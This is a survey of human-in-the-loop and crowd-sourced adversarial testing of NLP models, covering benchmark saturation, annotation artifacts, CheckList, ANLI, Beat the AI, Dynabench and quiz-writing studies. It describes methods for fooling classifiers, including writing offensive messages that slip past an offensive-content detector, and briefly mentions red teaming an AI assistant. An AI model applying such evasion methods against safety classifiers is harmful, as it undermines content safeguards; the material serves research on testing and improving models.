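# Human-in-the-loop and crowd-sourced adversarial testing of NLP models: Dynabench, AdaTest and related methods

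## Fixed test sets and why people began writing tests against a live model

Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of computer science that deals with human language. Its programs do things like sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable or flag abusive messages. Researchers usually judge such a program, or model, by running it on inputs with known answers and counting how many it gets right. In human-in-the-loop adversarial testing, a person (the tester) instead writes or picks inputs while the model under test (the target model) is running, sees each answer as it comes, and keeps the inputs that the model gets wrong. "Adversarial" means only that the tester is trying to make the model fail. Many of these projects recruit testers online for small payments. These testers are called crowdworkers, and testing done this way is called crowd-sourced.

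### How a fixed test set works

A fixed test set, or static benchmark, is a set of inputs and correct answers that is collected once and then reused. Its makers typically gather a large pool of examples from one source and split it into a training part and a test part. Developers train a model on the first part and test it on the second only at the end. The result is a single figure, usually accuracy, which is the share of test inputs the model got right.

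*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) brought nine existing English datasets together under this arrangement. One of them, SST-2, has about 67,000 training sentences and 1,800 test sentences from movie reviews. A research team ran its system on the test inputs for all nine tasks and uploaded the predictions to a website, which kept some of the correct answers private. The site scored each task, averaged the scores and placed the system on a public leaderboard.

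A fixed test set is easy to run and asks every model the same questions. But if training and test sentences both come from movie reviews, a model can do well by relying on patterns that work on movie reviews and fail on other text. Rare phenomena also have little effect on the score. Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, gave the example of negation, which appears in so few sentences of a typical corpus that a system can ignore it with almost no loss in score. A single average score also doesn't show where the errors are.

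### Four recurring tasks

Most research on live testing up to 2021 used the four tasks that Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) chose in *Dynabench* as a cross-section of the field.

In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It labels the hypothesis as definitely true given the premise (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). For example, the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" entails the hypothesis "There are at least three people on a loading dock".

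In extractive question answering, the model receives a passage and a question and must answer with a stretch of words copied from the passage. Given the passage "Aaron is not a writer. Rebecca is." and the question "Who is a writer?", the model should return "Rebecca".

Sentiment analysis classifies a text as positive, negative or, in many versions, neutral. A model should label "The food is not poor" as positive or neutral.

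Hate speech detection is the task of deciding whether a statement expresses hatred of people because of a protected characteristic such as race or religion. In an invented example, "People of that faith are vermin" is hateful and "Rats are vermin" is not, although both end in "are vermin".

### Saturation

GLUE was released in April 2018. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reports that the average score rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 by 24 May 2019, and that its human annotators scored 87.1. By early July 2019, some fifteen months after GLUE's release, a model had scored 88.4, and *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) declared the benchmark no longer suitable for measuring progress. It introduced a harder set of eight tasks as a replacement, which lasted little longer. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) put Microsoft's DeBERTa model at 90.3 on SuperGLUE,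 against 89.8 for humans.

Researchers call this saturation, meaning that the best models score so high that the test can no longer be used to distinguish them. Nangia and Bowman describe their human score as a conservative estimate in the paper's title. Their annotators were non-experts who learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples. GLUE also included a diagnostic set of 1,100 inference examples, which experts wrote to test particular features of language such as double negation. On a scale where 0 is uninformed guessing and 1 is perfect, people scored 0.80 on this set. Models scored 0.42 in the same summer that they overtook people on the main benchmark.

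### Annotation artifacts

A test set can give misleading results long before it saturates. To build SNLI, a large inference dataset, crowdworkers read premises taken from image captions and wrote three hypotheses for each: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The labels describe how a hypothesis relates to its premise, so the hypothesis alone should not be enough to predict them. The classifier still chose the right label for 67.0% of the SNLI test set, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied text, it was right about 53% of the time, compared with 35% for guessing.

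This happens because people paid to write hundreds of sentences fall into habits. To contradict a caption, they add "nobody" or "not", or say that someone is sleeping, which rules out nearly any other activity. To write a sentence that must be true, they generalise, for example by replacing "dog" with "animal". To write one that might be true, they add a purpose, such as saying that the woman on the loading dock sells her sticks to help provide for her family. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their sample premise was about two dogs running through a field, and the sample answers included "There are animals outdoors" and some puppies running "to catch a stick". An annotation artifact is an accidental pattern of this kind that lets a model guess the label without doing the task.

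The crude classifier's success does not prove that better models exploit the same pattern. To test whether they do, Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into easy examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and hard examples, which it had got wrong. The strongest of the three inference models they tried scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. The overall score therefore overstated the model's ability at inference, but it did reflect some ability. The score on the hard part is about twice what guessing would yield, and some easy examples are easy for legitimate reasons, since "animal" does follow from "dog".

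Artifacts are hard to remove from a finished dataset because deleting examples can create new ones. If the makers delete every contradiction that contains the word "no", then "no" becomes a sign that the label is entailment or neutral. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on inference data written by language models. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (April 2026) still addresses artifacts in SNLI, where the leading cues for contradiction are "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

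### CheckList

If the shared source is the problem, one solution is to write the test inputs deliberately. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, took this idea from software engineering, where testers check what a program does with chosen inputs without examining its internals. Their method, CheckList, is a grid. The rows are capabilities, or things a model needs to handle in any task, such as vocabulary, negation, names, typing errors, the order of events, and who did what to whom. The columns are three types of test, and the tester tries to fill each cell with tests.

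A minimum functionality test is a set of simple inputs with known answers that all test one behaviour. Testers usually generate these inputs from templates in CheckList. For example, the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." has three gaps. If the tester supplies "didn't" and "can't say I" for the first, "love" and "like" for the second, and "food", "flight" and "service" for the third, the software produces all twelve combinations, from "I didn't love the food." to "I can't say I like the service." A sentiment model should label all of them negative. The November 2019 version of Google's commercial sentiment service failed on 76.4% of the sentences in a test of this form.

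An invariance test changes a detail of an existing input that should not affect the model's answer. When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped one place name for another in tweets to airlines, Google's sentiment service changed its prediction 20.8% of the time. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make it more positive, yet additions of this kind raised the service's sentiment score in 34.6% of cases. Both tests only compare two answers from the same model, so testers can use any amount of unlabelled text.

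Models that scored well on standard test sets still failed on simple examples. After training on the SST-2 dataset, BERT, a research model that Google released in 2018, was right on 91.5% of the validation sentences that contained a negation, but it failed 84.8% of the time on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." A larger version of BERT scored 93.2 out of 100 on SQuAD, the standard question-answering set, but failed every time on questions like "Aaron is an editor, Mark is an actor. Who is not an actor?"

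These failure rates count failures among sentences designed to target a weakness, so they do not show how often a customer would run into one. A few also have a simple explanation. For example, BERT failed on 98.4% of sentences like "This aircraft is not private", which should be neutral, because its training data had only positive and negative labels. The models are also long obsolete. Even so, it remains true that a model can score above 90% on sentences with negation and still not handle negation.

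CheckList's templates generate many sentences, but a person still has to suspect a weakness, write a template to test it and find words to fill the gaps. A language model helps with the last step. Given "I really ___ the flight", it suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", and the tester sorts them. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that writing tests from scratch takes considerable creativity and effort and often results in low coverage. They spent about five hours with the Microsoft team behind a commercial sentiment model. The team thought up roughly 30 tests, had time to build about 20 with the researchers' help, and found many bugs that its own extensive testing had missed.

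A second study measured the effort more closely. It gave 18 people with NLP experience, split into three groups of six, two hours each to test a BERT model that judged whether two questions had the same meaning.

| Help given | Tests written per person | Sentences or pairs per test | Bugs worth fixing per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| List of capabilities | 10.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
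| List, templates and word suggestions | 13.5 | 198.0 | 6.2 |

Adding templates to the list made the tests about forty times bigger but hardly raised the number of bugs found. Most of the increase in bugs came from the list itself, a page of suggestions about what to look for. The figures are rough because each group had six people, and participants graded the seriousness of their own bugs, though a new person who regraded them got nearly identical totals. Even so, the results suggest that participants lacked ideas about what to test more than they lacked test sentences.

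### Letting the model's answers guide the search

A finished CheckList suite is also a fixed test set, reused across models, and the ideas for its tests come mostly from a list. A tester who sees the model's answers can also get ideas from its latest mistake. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) built a game on this nearly a decade before CheckList. It tested a classifier used to keep advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Such pages make up less than 0.1% of the web, so if the classifier is right 95% of the time, an inspector sampling at random has to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that it missed. The game instead paid crowdworkers to search for errors. In the first design, workers submitted web addresses and sometimes waited hours for the result. Showing them the classifier's verdict immediately removed the delay, but workers then concentrated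 on the easier error to find, harmless pages that the classifier flagged, and some submitted random addresses and claimed that the classifier was wrong. The final design had separate tasks for the two kinds of error and paid more, up to 50 cents, the more confident the classifier had been in its mistake. Of the pages that workers submitted, 27% exposed an error in the hate-speech classifier, compared with 9% of pages in a conventional sample spread over all confidence levels. For a second classifier, which detected adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. The classifier had been completely confident in a quarter of the errors that workers found.

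The other precedent for this work was Build It Break It Fix It, a software security contest that Ettinger and colleagues adapted for language in 2017. Teams of builders submitted sentiment classifiers, and teams of breakers studied samples of their output. The breakers then took real review sentences and altered each one slightly, hoping that a system would get one version right and the other wrong. "I love this movie!" might become "I'm mad for this movie!", where "mad" could mislead a system that counts angry words. Each of the six systems broke on 24% to 29% of the pairs. The organisers also found some of the breakers' labels questionable and recommended that outsiders check them in future.

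The breakers in that contest worked without a live model. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, gave crowdworkers a running classifier for offensive messages and asked them to write messages that they found offensive but the classifier marked safe. Workers had two tries for each point, so they could learn from a miss. After collecting 1,000 such messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on them and sent the workers back, for three rounds in all. For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages with no classifier to beat. Swearing and similar words appeared in 18.2% of those, but in only 2.6% of the first adversarial round and 1.2% of the third, where workers relied more on negation. On the adversarial test messages, the retrained classifier scored 67.6 out of 100 on a measure that balances missed offences against false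 alarms, while a classifier trained on the ordinary messages scored 41.8. On ordinary test messages, the retrained classifier scored lower, 83.7 against 88.0, so part of the gain was because each classifier did best on the kind of message it had been trained on.

Later work split into two families. In one, people still write the inputs, and a shared platform such as Dynabench provides the live model and other people to check the results. In the other, which includes AdaTest, a language model proposes the inputs and a person judges which are fair tests. This automates much of the test writing that CheckList left to its users.

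## Collecting model-fooling examples in rounds

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied the round-by-round approach of Dinan and colleagues to natural language inference. In each round, people wrote examples to fool one target model, and a stronger model then replaced it. The resulting dataset, ANLI, has about 169,000 examples, and Dynabench later built its inference task on it.

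### One round of ANLI

The writers were crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each writer received a passage of a few sentences and one of the three inference labels, and had to write a hypothesis for which that label was correct but the model would predict another. The instructions avoided the labels' technical names and asked for a statement that was "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither, given the passage. Because writers did not choose the label, they could not concentrate on the easiest kind of error to find, as workers had done in Attenberg and colleagues' game.

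One passage was a short biography of Eduard Schulte, a German industrialist who was among the first to tell the Allies about the Holocaust. The writer had to produce a hypothesis that contradicted the passage, and called Schulte "the only person to warn the Allies of the atrocities of the Nazis". This is a contradiction because "among the first" implies that there were others. The target model, a version of BERT, labelled the hypothesis neutral, meaning that the passage neither supported nor contradicted it.

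After each attempt, the screen displayed the probability the model had given each label, so the writer could see whether a change of wording had brought the model closer to a mistake. The writer kept trying with the same passage and label until the model made a wrong prediction, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. Successful writers also explained why they thought the model had failed. One had described a journalist's assassination by writing that another person "laid waste to" him, and suspected that the model did not know the phrase. These explanations are guesses, since the writers saw only the model's output.

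Two other workers labelled each claimed error, because a disagreement between writer and model doesn't show which of them is wrong, and writers had a reason to claim errors, since they earned a bonus for each confirmed one. If both workers agreed with the writer, the example counted as a confirmed model error. If only one did, a third worker could settle it. In the Schulte case, both chose contradiction. Another writer had a passage that contrasted melee weapons, meant for hand-to-hand fighting, with ranged weapons, and wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The writer labelled this a contradiction, and the model labelled it entailment. One worker chose contradiction, another chose neutral, and the third agreed with the writer.

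When two validators agreed on a label that differed from the writer's, their label replaced the writer's, and the example could go only into the training data. The researchers discarded examples on which the validators reached no agreement.

At the end of the round, Nie and colleagues built a test set containing only confirmed model errors, in equal numbers for each label. The training set also included the hypotheses that the model had labelled correctly, which nobody had checked. Some workers wrote only for the test set, so that a model could not raise its score by learning their writing habits from the training data. The researchers then trained a new model on the older inference datasets and the new examples, picked new passages and started again.

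When Meta AI (2020) announced the dataset, it described the task as "impossible to saturate" because researchers could always add a round. That can be true only of the procedure, since each finished round produces a fixed test set that can saturate like any other.

### Claimed errors and confirmed errors

Collecting examples this way produces two error rates. The claimed error rate is the share of all examples on which the model's answer differs from the writer's label. The validated model error rate, which Kiela and colleagues abbreviate to vMER, includes only those disagreements where other people have confirmed the writer's label.

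Suppose writers produce 200 examples and the model's prediction differs from the writer's label on 60. The claimed error rate is 60/200, or 30%. If validators confirm 45 of the 60, the vMER is 45/200, or 22.5%. The other 15, whose labels were wrong or disputed, no longer count as errors but stay in the total of 200.

Like CheckList's failure rates, neither figure measures how often an ordinary user would encounter an error. The vMER also depends on how skilled the writers are and how much usable material the passages contain. Nie and colleagues treat a lower rate as a sign of a better model only if both stay constant. Allowing ten tries instead of five may also lower the rate by itself, because writers stuck on an unpromising passage add more failed attempts to the total.

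For similar reasons, Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing the vMER of different tasks, which had different interfaces and target models. Even for a single task, published figures can be hard to reconcile. Kiela and colleagues report a vMER of 33.24% for inference, over four rounds and 170,294 examples. About 169,000 of those examples come from ANLI's three rounds, for which Nie and colleagues report a rate of 9.52%. Even if every example in the small fourth round had been a confirmed error, the combined rate would be only about 10%, so the two teams must have calculated the rate differently.

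### Three rounds against stronger models

In the first round of ANLI, writers tried to fool a large version of BERT that Nie and colleagues had trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. For the second round, the researchers switched to RoBERTa, a 2019 model with BERT's basic design and more thorough training, and used a group of RoBERTa models, called an ensemble, instead of a single one. They trained these models on SNLI, MultiNLI, the examples from round 1 and FEVER, a collection of claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia. For the third round, they again used a RoBERTa ensemble and added the examples from round 2 to the training data.

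The passages in the first two rounds were Wikipedia extracts of 250 to 600 characters. The third round added news, fiction, transcripts of court cases and presidential debates, how-to instructions, and longer passages from an older inference dataset. The last column of the table covers only the Wikipedia part of that round.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
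| Target model | BERT | RoBERTa ensemble | RoBERTa ensemble | RoBERTa ensemble |
| Passages | 2,080 | 2,694 | 6,002 | 1,000 |
| Examples | 18,946 | 47,460 | 102,859 | 20,320 |
| Claimed error rate | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% | 14.79% |
| vMER | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% | 6.92% |
| Tries per confirmed error, mean (median) | 3.4 (2) | 6.4 (4) | 6.4 (4) | 7.4 (5) |
| Seconds per confirmed error, mean (median) | 199 (125) | 355 (189) | 284 (157) | 337 (190) |

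The vMER was nearly one in five in round 1 and below one in ten in rounds 2 and 3. It rose slightly between rounds 2 and 3, but only because of the new kinds of passage. On Wikipedia passages it kept falling, to 6.92%. Round 1 produced roughly 3,500 confirmed errors from 19,000 examples, while round 2 produced about 3,800 from 47,000.

Validation also became more important. Validators confirmed about 62% of claimed errors in round 1 but only about 49% in later rounds. The share fell because real model errors became rarer much faster than bad or disputable labels did, not because writers became much more careless. Unconfirmed claims fell only slightly, from 11% of all examples in round 1 to about 9% in rounds 2 and 3. In round 3, the claimed error rate made the model look about twice as easy to fool as it was.

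Nie and colleagues saw the falling rate as impressive progress for three rounds, but thought models still had a long way to go if untrained workers could fool them fairly easily. It is harder to say what caused the fall, because between rounds 1 and 2 the researchers changed the type of model, the number of tries and the pay, as well as the training data, which now included the writers' examples.

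Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of retraining in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. They collected 20 rounds of inference examples in about 20 days, using the same ten paragraphs from old books throughout. One group of workers wrote against a RoBERTa model that never changed. A second group started with the same model, but the researchers retrained it after every round on everything the group had written. A third group wrote without a model. Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round, and all three worked at the same times of day. Workers wrote ten hypotheses in a row for one paragraph, which gave them time to learn how the model behaved.

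The rate at which workers fooled the unchanging model stayed roughly level over the 20 rounds, while the rate for the retrained model fell. If tiredness or a shortage of ideas had caused the decline, both rates should have fallen, so retraining does seem to make a model harder to fool. The speed of the decline is less informative, because with only ten paragraphs a model can learn a good deal about the paragraphs themselves. Wallace and colleagues chose such a small number so that the model would improve quickly. The rate for the unchanging model also varied between rounds, which they attribute to some workers being better at fooling it than others. A small change in vMER between two rounds can therefore come from a change of workers.

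Training on model-fooling examples can make a model harder to fool without making it better in general. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, found that models trained on these examples usually did worse on ordinary test sets from other sources, though Wallace and colleagues found a benefit after many rounds.

### Beat the AI: deciding when an answer is wrong

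An inference model picks one of three labels, so software can tell at once whether it agrees with the writer. This is harder in extractive question answering, because two different stretches of text can both be acceptable answers. In *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), workers read a Wikipedia passage from SQuAD, wrote a question about it and highlighted the answer. The target model then answered the question, and the software compared the two answers automatically by calculating how much they overlapped.

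The measure of overlap, called F1, combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the words in the model's answer that also occur in the writer's. Recall is the share of the words in the writer's answer that also occur in the model's. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the writer highlights "New York" and the model returns "New York City", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. Bartolo and colleagues counted the model's answer as correct if F1 was above 0.4, so here the writer has to try again. They chose this low threshold after early trials so that slightly longer or shorter versions of a correct answer would not count as errors.

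The rule can go wrong in both directions. If the model had answered "New Jersey", it would have matched one of the two words in "New York", for an F1 of 0.5, and the software would have counted the wrong answer as correct. A correct answer can also be counted as wrong when the writer's answer is very short. If the writer's answer is "1993" and the model's is "late in the spring of 1993", the F1 is below 0.4, so the writer appears to have fooled the model. The first mistake only loses a usable question, but the second puts a false model error into the dataset. The validation step was not designed to catch this, because validators answered each question themselves and the researchers compared their answers with the writer's, not the model's.

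Bartolo and colleagues ran the whole collection three times, each time targeting a different model: BiDAF, BERT or RoBERTa. BERT and RoBERTa had first learned from large amounts of general text, unlike BiDAF, an older type of model from 2017. All three had then trained on SQuAD. For each model, workers produced 12,000 questions that it got wrong. Workers earned $2 per task and could submit up to five such questions in each.

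| Target model | F1 on SQuAD | Attempts that fooled it | Mean time per task | Questions people could answer | Human F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.5 | 59.4% | 9 min 12 s | 88.0% | 78.5 |
| BERT | 90.3 | 47.1% | 12 min 2 s | 85.4% | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 93.6 | 44.0% | 11 min 26 s | 82.6% | 73.7 |

The better the target model was on SQuAD, the less often writers fooled it. They needed about 1.7 attempts per success against BiDAF and 2.3 against RoBERTa. Workers also took clearly longer on tasks with BERT and RoBERTa than on those with BiDAF, but slightly less time with RoBERTa than with BERT. These times, from Bartolo and colleagues, are for a whole task, so they don't fully support Kiela and colleagues' statement that the time per valid example went up with stronger models.

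The fooling rates in the table are claimed error rates. The researchers showed each question in the validation and test sets to at least three other workers, and counted it as answerable if at least one worker's answer matched the writer's. This standard is more lenient than ANLI's, where two validators had to agree with the writer. If the same share of all the questions is answerable, the vMER is very roughly 52% for BiDAF, 40% for BERT and 36% for RoBERTa.

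People also found the questions harder as the target model improved. The last column gives the overlap between the writer's answer and that of one randomly chosen validator, which fell by almost five points from BiDAF to RoBERTa. Exact match, a stricter measure, was slightly higher on the BERT questions (63.9%) than on the BiDAF questions (62.6%), but lowest on the RoBERTa questions (58.7%). The lower scores could mean that writers had to ask more difficult questions, or that more of their questions were unclear. Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge that difficult questions become harder to tell apart from unclear ones as questions get more complex.

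A comparison with ordinary SQuAD questions gives some direct evidence that the questions became more demanding. The passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57 of 100 sampled SQuAD questions, compared with 8 in 100 questions written against BiDAF. The adversarial writers relied more on paraphrase, outside knowledge and questions that took several steps to answer, and they used the last two more often as the target model got stronger.

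### Why writers return to the same trick

Writers are paid for fooling the model, so someone who finds that it mishandles ages or dates has an incentive to keep writing about them. If many writers find the same weakness, the dataset fills up with one kind of example. In *Beat the AI*, 11 of 100 sampled questions written against BiDAF required a comparison, such as which of two people was elected earlier, compared with 1 of 100 for BERT and 3 of 100 for RoBERTa, although all the passages came from SQuAD. Comparisons seem to have been a particular weakness of BiDAF. It scored only 8.6 on DROP, a separate question set in which 60% of the sampled questions were comparisons, while BERT scored 28.9 and RoBERTa 39.4. The samples are small, but the pattern is consistent with writers finding this weakness and reusing it.

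Retraining should make a trick that fooled the previous model less effective. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, describe how this would work for numbers. If the first model is bad with numbers, writers produce many numerical examples. The second model trains on them and improves, so numerical examples succeed less often and fewer of them enter the next dataset. A linguist spent several hundred hours labelling the kinds of reasoning required by all 3,200 examples in ANLI's development sets (used to tune models before the final test). Numerical reasoning was involved in 40.8% of the examples in round 1, 38.5% in round 2 and 20.3% in round 3. One numerical example described two films with the same title, released in 1978 and 2004, and its hypothesis read "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old." It was labelled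 entailment, which was correct only in 2019.

These figures support the explanation less than they seem to. The second model had trained on the numerical examples from round 1, yet the share of numerical examples fell by only about two points in round 2. The large drop came in round 3, when the passages changed. Nie and colleagues found numbers in 72% of the passages in the round 1 development set, 73% in round 2 and 42% in round 3. They note that most Wikipedia articles give dates in their first line and that writers appeared to prefer hypotheses about those dates. Writers may have used numbers so often partly because so many passages contained them.

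Writing against a model does not have to make the examples less varied overall. People who write without a model also have habits, as the artifacts in SNLI showed. Wallace and colleagues found that examples written against the retrained model had more varied vocabulary and sentence structure, and fewer artifacts, than examples written with no model. Bartolo and colleagues also judged their own questions more diverse than SQuAD's.

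Another danger is that progress becomes cyclical. Writers concentrate on the latest model's weakness, the researchers retrain on the writers' examples, and the new model loses an ability that an earlier round tested. Kiela and colleagues therefore recommend scoring each model on all previous rounds and on any good fixed test set, perhaps with more weight on recent rounds.

### Ensembles as the target

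Two copies of a model with the same design and training data will still make different mistakes, because training involves chance in the starting values of parts of the model and in the order of the examples. Bartolo and colleagues measured how much this mattered by retraining each of their three target models ten times. By design, the original BERT had given the exact answer to none of the questions in its set, but the new copies gave the exact answer to 19.7% of its validation questions on average. The figure was 15.7% for RoBERTa and 10.7% for BiDAF. A substantial minority of the questions had therefore exposed errors specific to one training run. Bartolo and colleagues suggested that future projects use several models as the target.

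Nie and colleagues had already done this in the second and third rounds of ANLI. They trained several copies of RoBERTa with different random starting points, and the software picked one at random for each attempt. A writer who found a quirk of one copy would probably face another copy the next time, so only tricks that fooled most copies kept working. To record an error, a writer had to fool only the selected copy, because the software did not combine the copies' predictions.

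The results suggest that writers found weaknesses the copies shared. The target models scored only 19.3% on the round 2 test set and 20.4% on round 3, below the 33% expected from guessing. If writers had mostly caught the quirks of single copies, the other copies would have answered many of the same examples correctly, raising these scores.

Copies of RoBERTa have the same design and were pretrained on the same text, so they share many weaknesses that a different model might not have. For the fourth round of inference examples, on Dynabench, Kiela and colleagues combined two models with different designs to make the data less biased against either one. They also asked writers to explain separately why the label was right and why the model might have been wrong.

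Kiela and colleagues acknowledge that an ensemble can stand in for future models only if its members are already good at the task. For example, BiDAF failed completely on the questions written to fool it, but RoBERTa, a later model, scored 74.1 on them after training on SQuAD and all three new datasets, only slightly below the human score of 78.5.

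## Who writes the tests and how their claims are checked

Organisers decide whom to recruit, what to pay for, what help to give and who checks the results. These choices affect how many model errors a project finds and how many of those are real. Most projects hire crowdworkers, because a dataset needs thousands of examples. For hate speech, Kiela and colleagues hired and trained analysts instead. Other projects have recruited quiz enthusiasts, or anyone who answered a public call.

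### What the pay rewards

If writers earn a bonus whenever the model's prediction differs from their label, they can earn it either by writing a sentence that the model misclassifies or by putting a wrong or doubtful label on a sentence that it classifies correctly. Mislabelling takes less effort and can be accidental, because a writer who gets a disagreement after many failed tries has little reason to reread the sentence and check the label.

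As models improve, a larger share of the model errors that writers claim are false, because real errors become rarer much faster than bad labels do, as in ANLI's later rounds. If writers mislabel 5% of examples, and the model gives the true answer on all of those and is wrong on only 4% of the rest, most of the claimed errors are false.

Nie and colleagues paid ANLI's writers a bonus only for confirmed errors, and validators confirmed about half of the claims. Whether the bonus led to the bad labels is unclear, because careful writers also make mistakes and ANLI had no group that worked without a bonus. Nie and colleagues suspect that the bonus helped, because writers trying to beat a model have more reason to do well than writers on an ordinary labelling task.

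Paying people for finished work, whatever the model does, gives them no reason to exaggerate their success, but it rewards speed. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers for the AI company Anthropic to talk with an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly, which researchers call red teaming. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five completed conversations. Some kept reusing one sentence pattern with a word or two changed. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the conversations.

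### An ambiguous sentence in a three-person vote

The usual defence against bad labels is to ask other people to judge the same examples. In an invented inference example, the passage reads "The museum is open to visitors on weekdays", and the writer has to produce a hypothesis that is definitely true. The writer submits "Visitors cannot enter the museum on Saturdays." The model predicts neutral, so the software records a claimed error. Many people would accept the writer's label, because a museum that opened on Saturdays would normally say so, but a stricter reader would choose neutral because the passage doesn't mention Saturdays.

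Under ANLI's rules, two validators label the pair. If one chooses entailment and the other neutral, a third person decides. If the third person chooses entailment, the sentence is a confirmed model error and can go into the test set. If they choose neutral, that label replaces the writer's, and the model was right. If they choose contradiction, the researchers discard the example because all three disagree.

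Whether a label survives therefore depends partly on which validators happen to check it. The table gives the chance that a label survives under each of three possible rules, assuming the validators choose independently. A "clear" label is one that 95% of readers would choose. The figure is 60% for an "ambiguous" label and 10% for a "wrong" one.

| Writer's label | All three validators must agree | Two of three must agree | One of three must agree |
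|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (95%) | 86% | 99% | over 99% |
| Ambiguous (60%) | 22% | 65% | 94% |
| Wrong (10%) | 0.1% | 3% | 27% |

A majority vote removes nearly all the wrong labels and keeps nearly all the clear examples, but it accepts about two-thirds of borderline sentences like the one about the museum, so a writer who is paid per confirmed error can still profit from them. Requiring a unanimous vote would reject most of these sentences, but it would also reject one in seven clear examples. *Beat the AI* used roughly the lenient rule in the last column.

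Voters have to pick a label, but an expert reviewing the example can also call it ambiguous. After ANLI's validators had finished, an expert annotator read 500 confirmed errors from each round and flagged 3% to 4% as ambiguous or debatable, which is a low rate but one person's opinion. Nie and colleagues also found that errors confirmed by vote were much more useful for training than unverified examples. A model trained on unverified examples from the later rounds did no better than random guessing.

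Organisers can screen people as well as examples. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) accepted only crowdworkers from Canada, the UK and the US who had completed at least 1,000 earlier tasks with an approval rate above 98%. Three other workers checked each question, and the researchers removed the work of anyone whose questions were valid less than 80% of the time. Of the 1,931 people who took part, 1,559 contributed to the final data.

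### Quiz writers who saw the model's evidence

In most of the projects so far, writers saw the model's answer and sometimes its confidence, but had to guess at its reasons. In *Trick Me If You Can* (2018), Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues gave writers more information and chose them for their skill. The writers came from Quizbowl, a competition for school and university teams. A Quizbowl question is a paragraph that starts with obscure clues and ends with easy ones, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer.

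As an author typed a question, the screen showed the model's five best guesses and the point at which it first got the answer right. It also highlighted the words that most influenced the guess. One author began a question about the composer Brahms with a clue naming Karl Ferdinand Pohl, and the model answered correctly almost at once. The author saw that Pohl's name appears in the Wikipedia article on Brahms, and described him instead as the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein. The model then guessed Chopin. Authors had no time limit, and could give up and submit a question that the model still answered correctly. The prizes were for questions that organisers read out at live matches between people and computers.

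In this way 115 people wrote 1,213 questions, 807 of them against a system based on a search engine and 406 against a neural network. To check that the questions were fair, Wallace and colleagues mixed 60 of them with 60 ordinary championship questions and read them to experienced players. The players answered 89.7% of the adversarial questions correctly and 84.2% of the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They also interrupted the adversarial questions earlier, with 41.6% of the question still unread, compared with 28.3% for the ordinary ones.

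Computers did much worse on the new questions. A third system, which no author had written against, answered 54.1% of ordinary questions but only 32.4% of those written against the search engine. The best Quizbowl system of the time had beaten a team of experts 475 to 200 on ordinary questions, but it lost 300 to 30 to a team of similar strength on the adversarial ones. The search engine, however, answered questions written against the neural network about as well as ordinary ones.

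*Beat the AI* left open whether its writers' questions were difficult or unclear. The quiz writers made questions harder for computers without making them harder for people. Their experience probably helped, and so did the format, since every question ends with a clue that most players recognise. The effect of displaying highlighted evidence is less certain, because the study compared their questions with ordinary quiz questions, not with adversarial questions written without the display. Still, several writers told the researchers that the display was most useful for exposing clues that other writers had overused, and the edit records include many cases where changing a highlighted word fooled the model.

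### Suggestions from a question generator

Few projects can recruit national quiz champions, but they can give crowdworkers something to start from, which is cheaper. For sentiment analysis, Kiela and colleagues found that workers who edited a sentence from a real review used more varied language than workers who wrote from scratch.

In *Models in the Loop*, a second model, which the researchers call a generative annotation assistant, gave workers a starting point. After reading a Wikipedia passage and highlighting an answer, a worker could press a button to get a suggested question, then accept it, edit it or ask for another. In some versions of the experiment, the assistant also suggested the answer. The target model was hard to fool. It was the best question-answering model on the Dynabench leaderboard at the time and had been trained on earlier adversarial questions.

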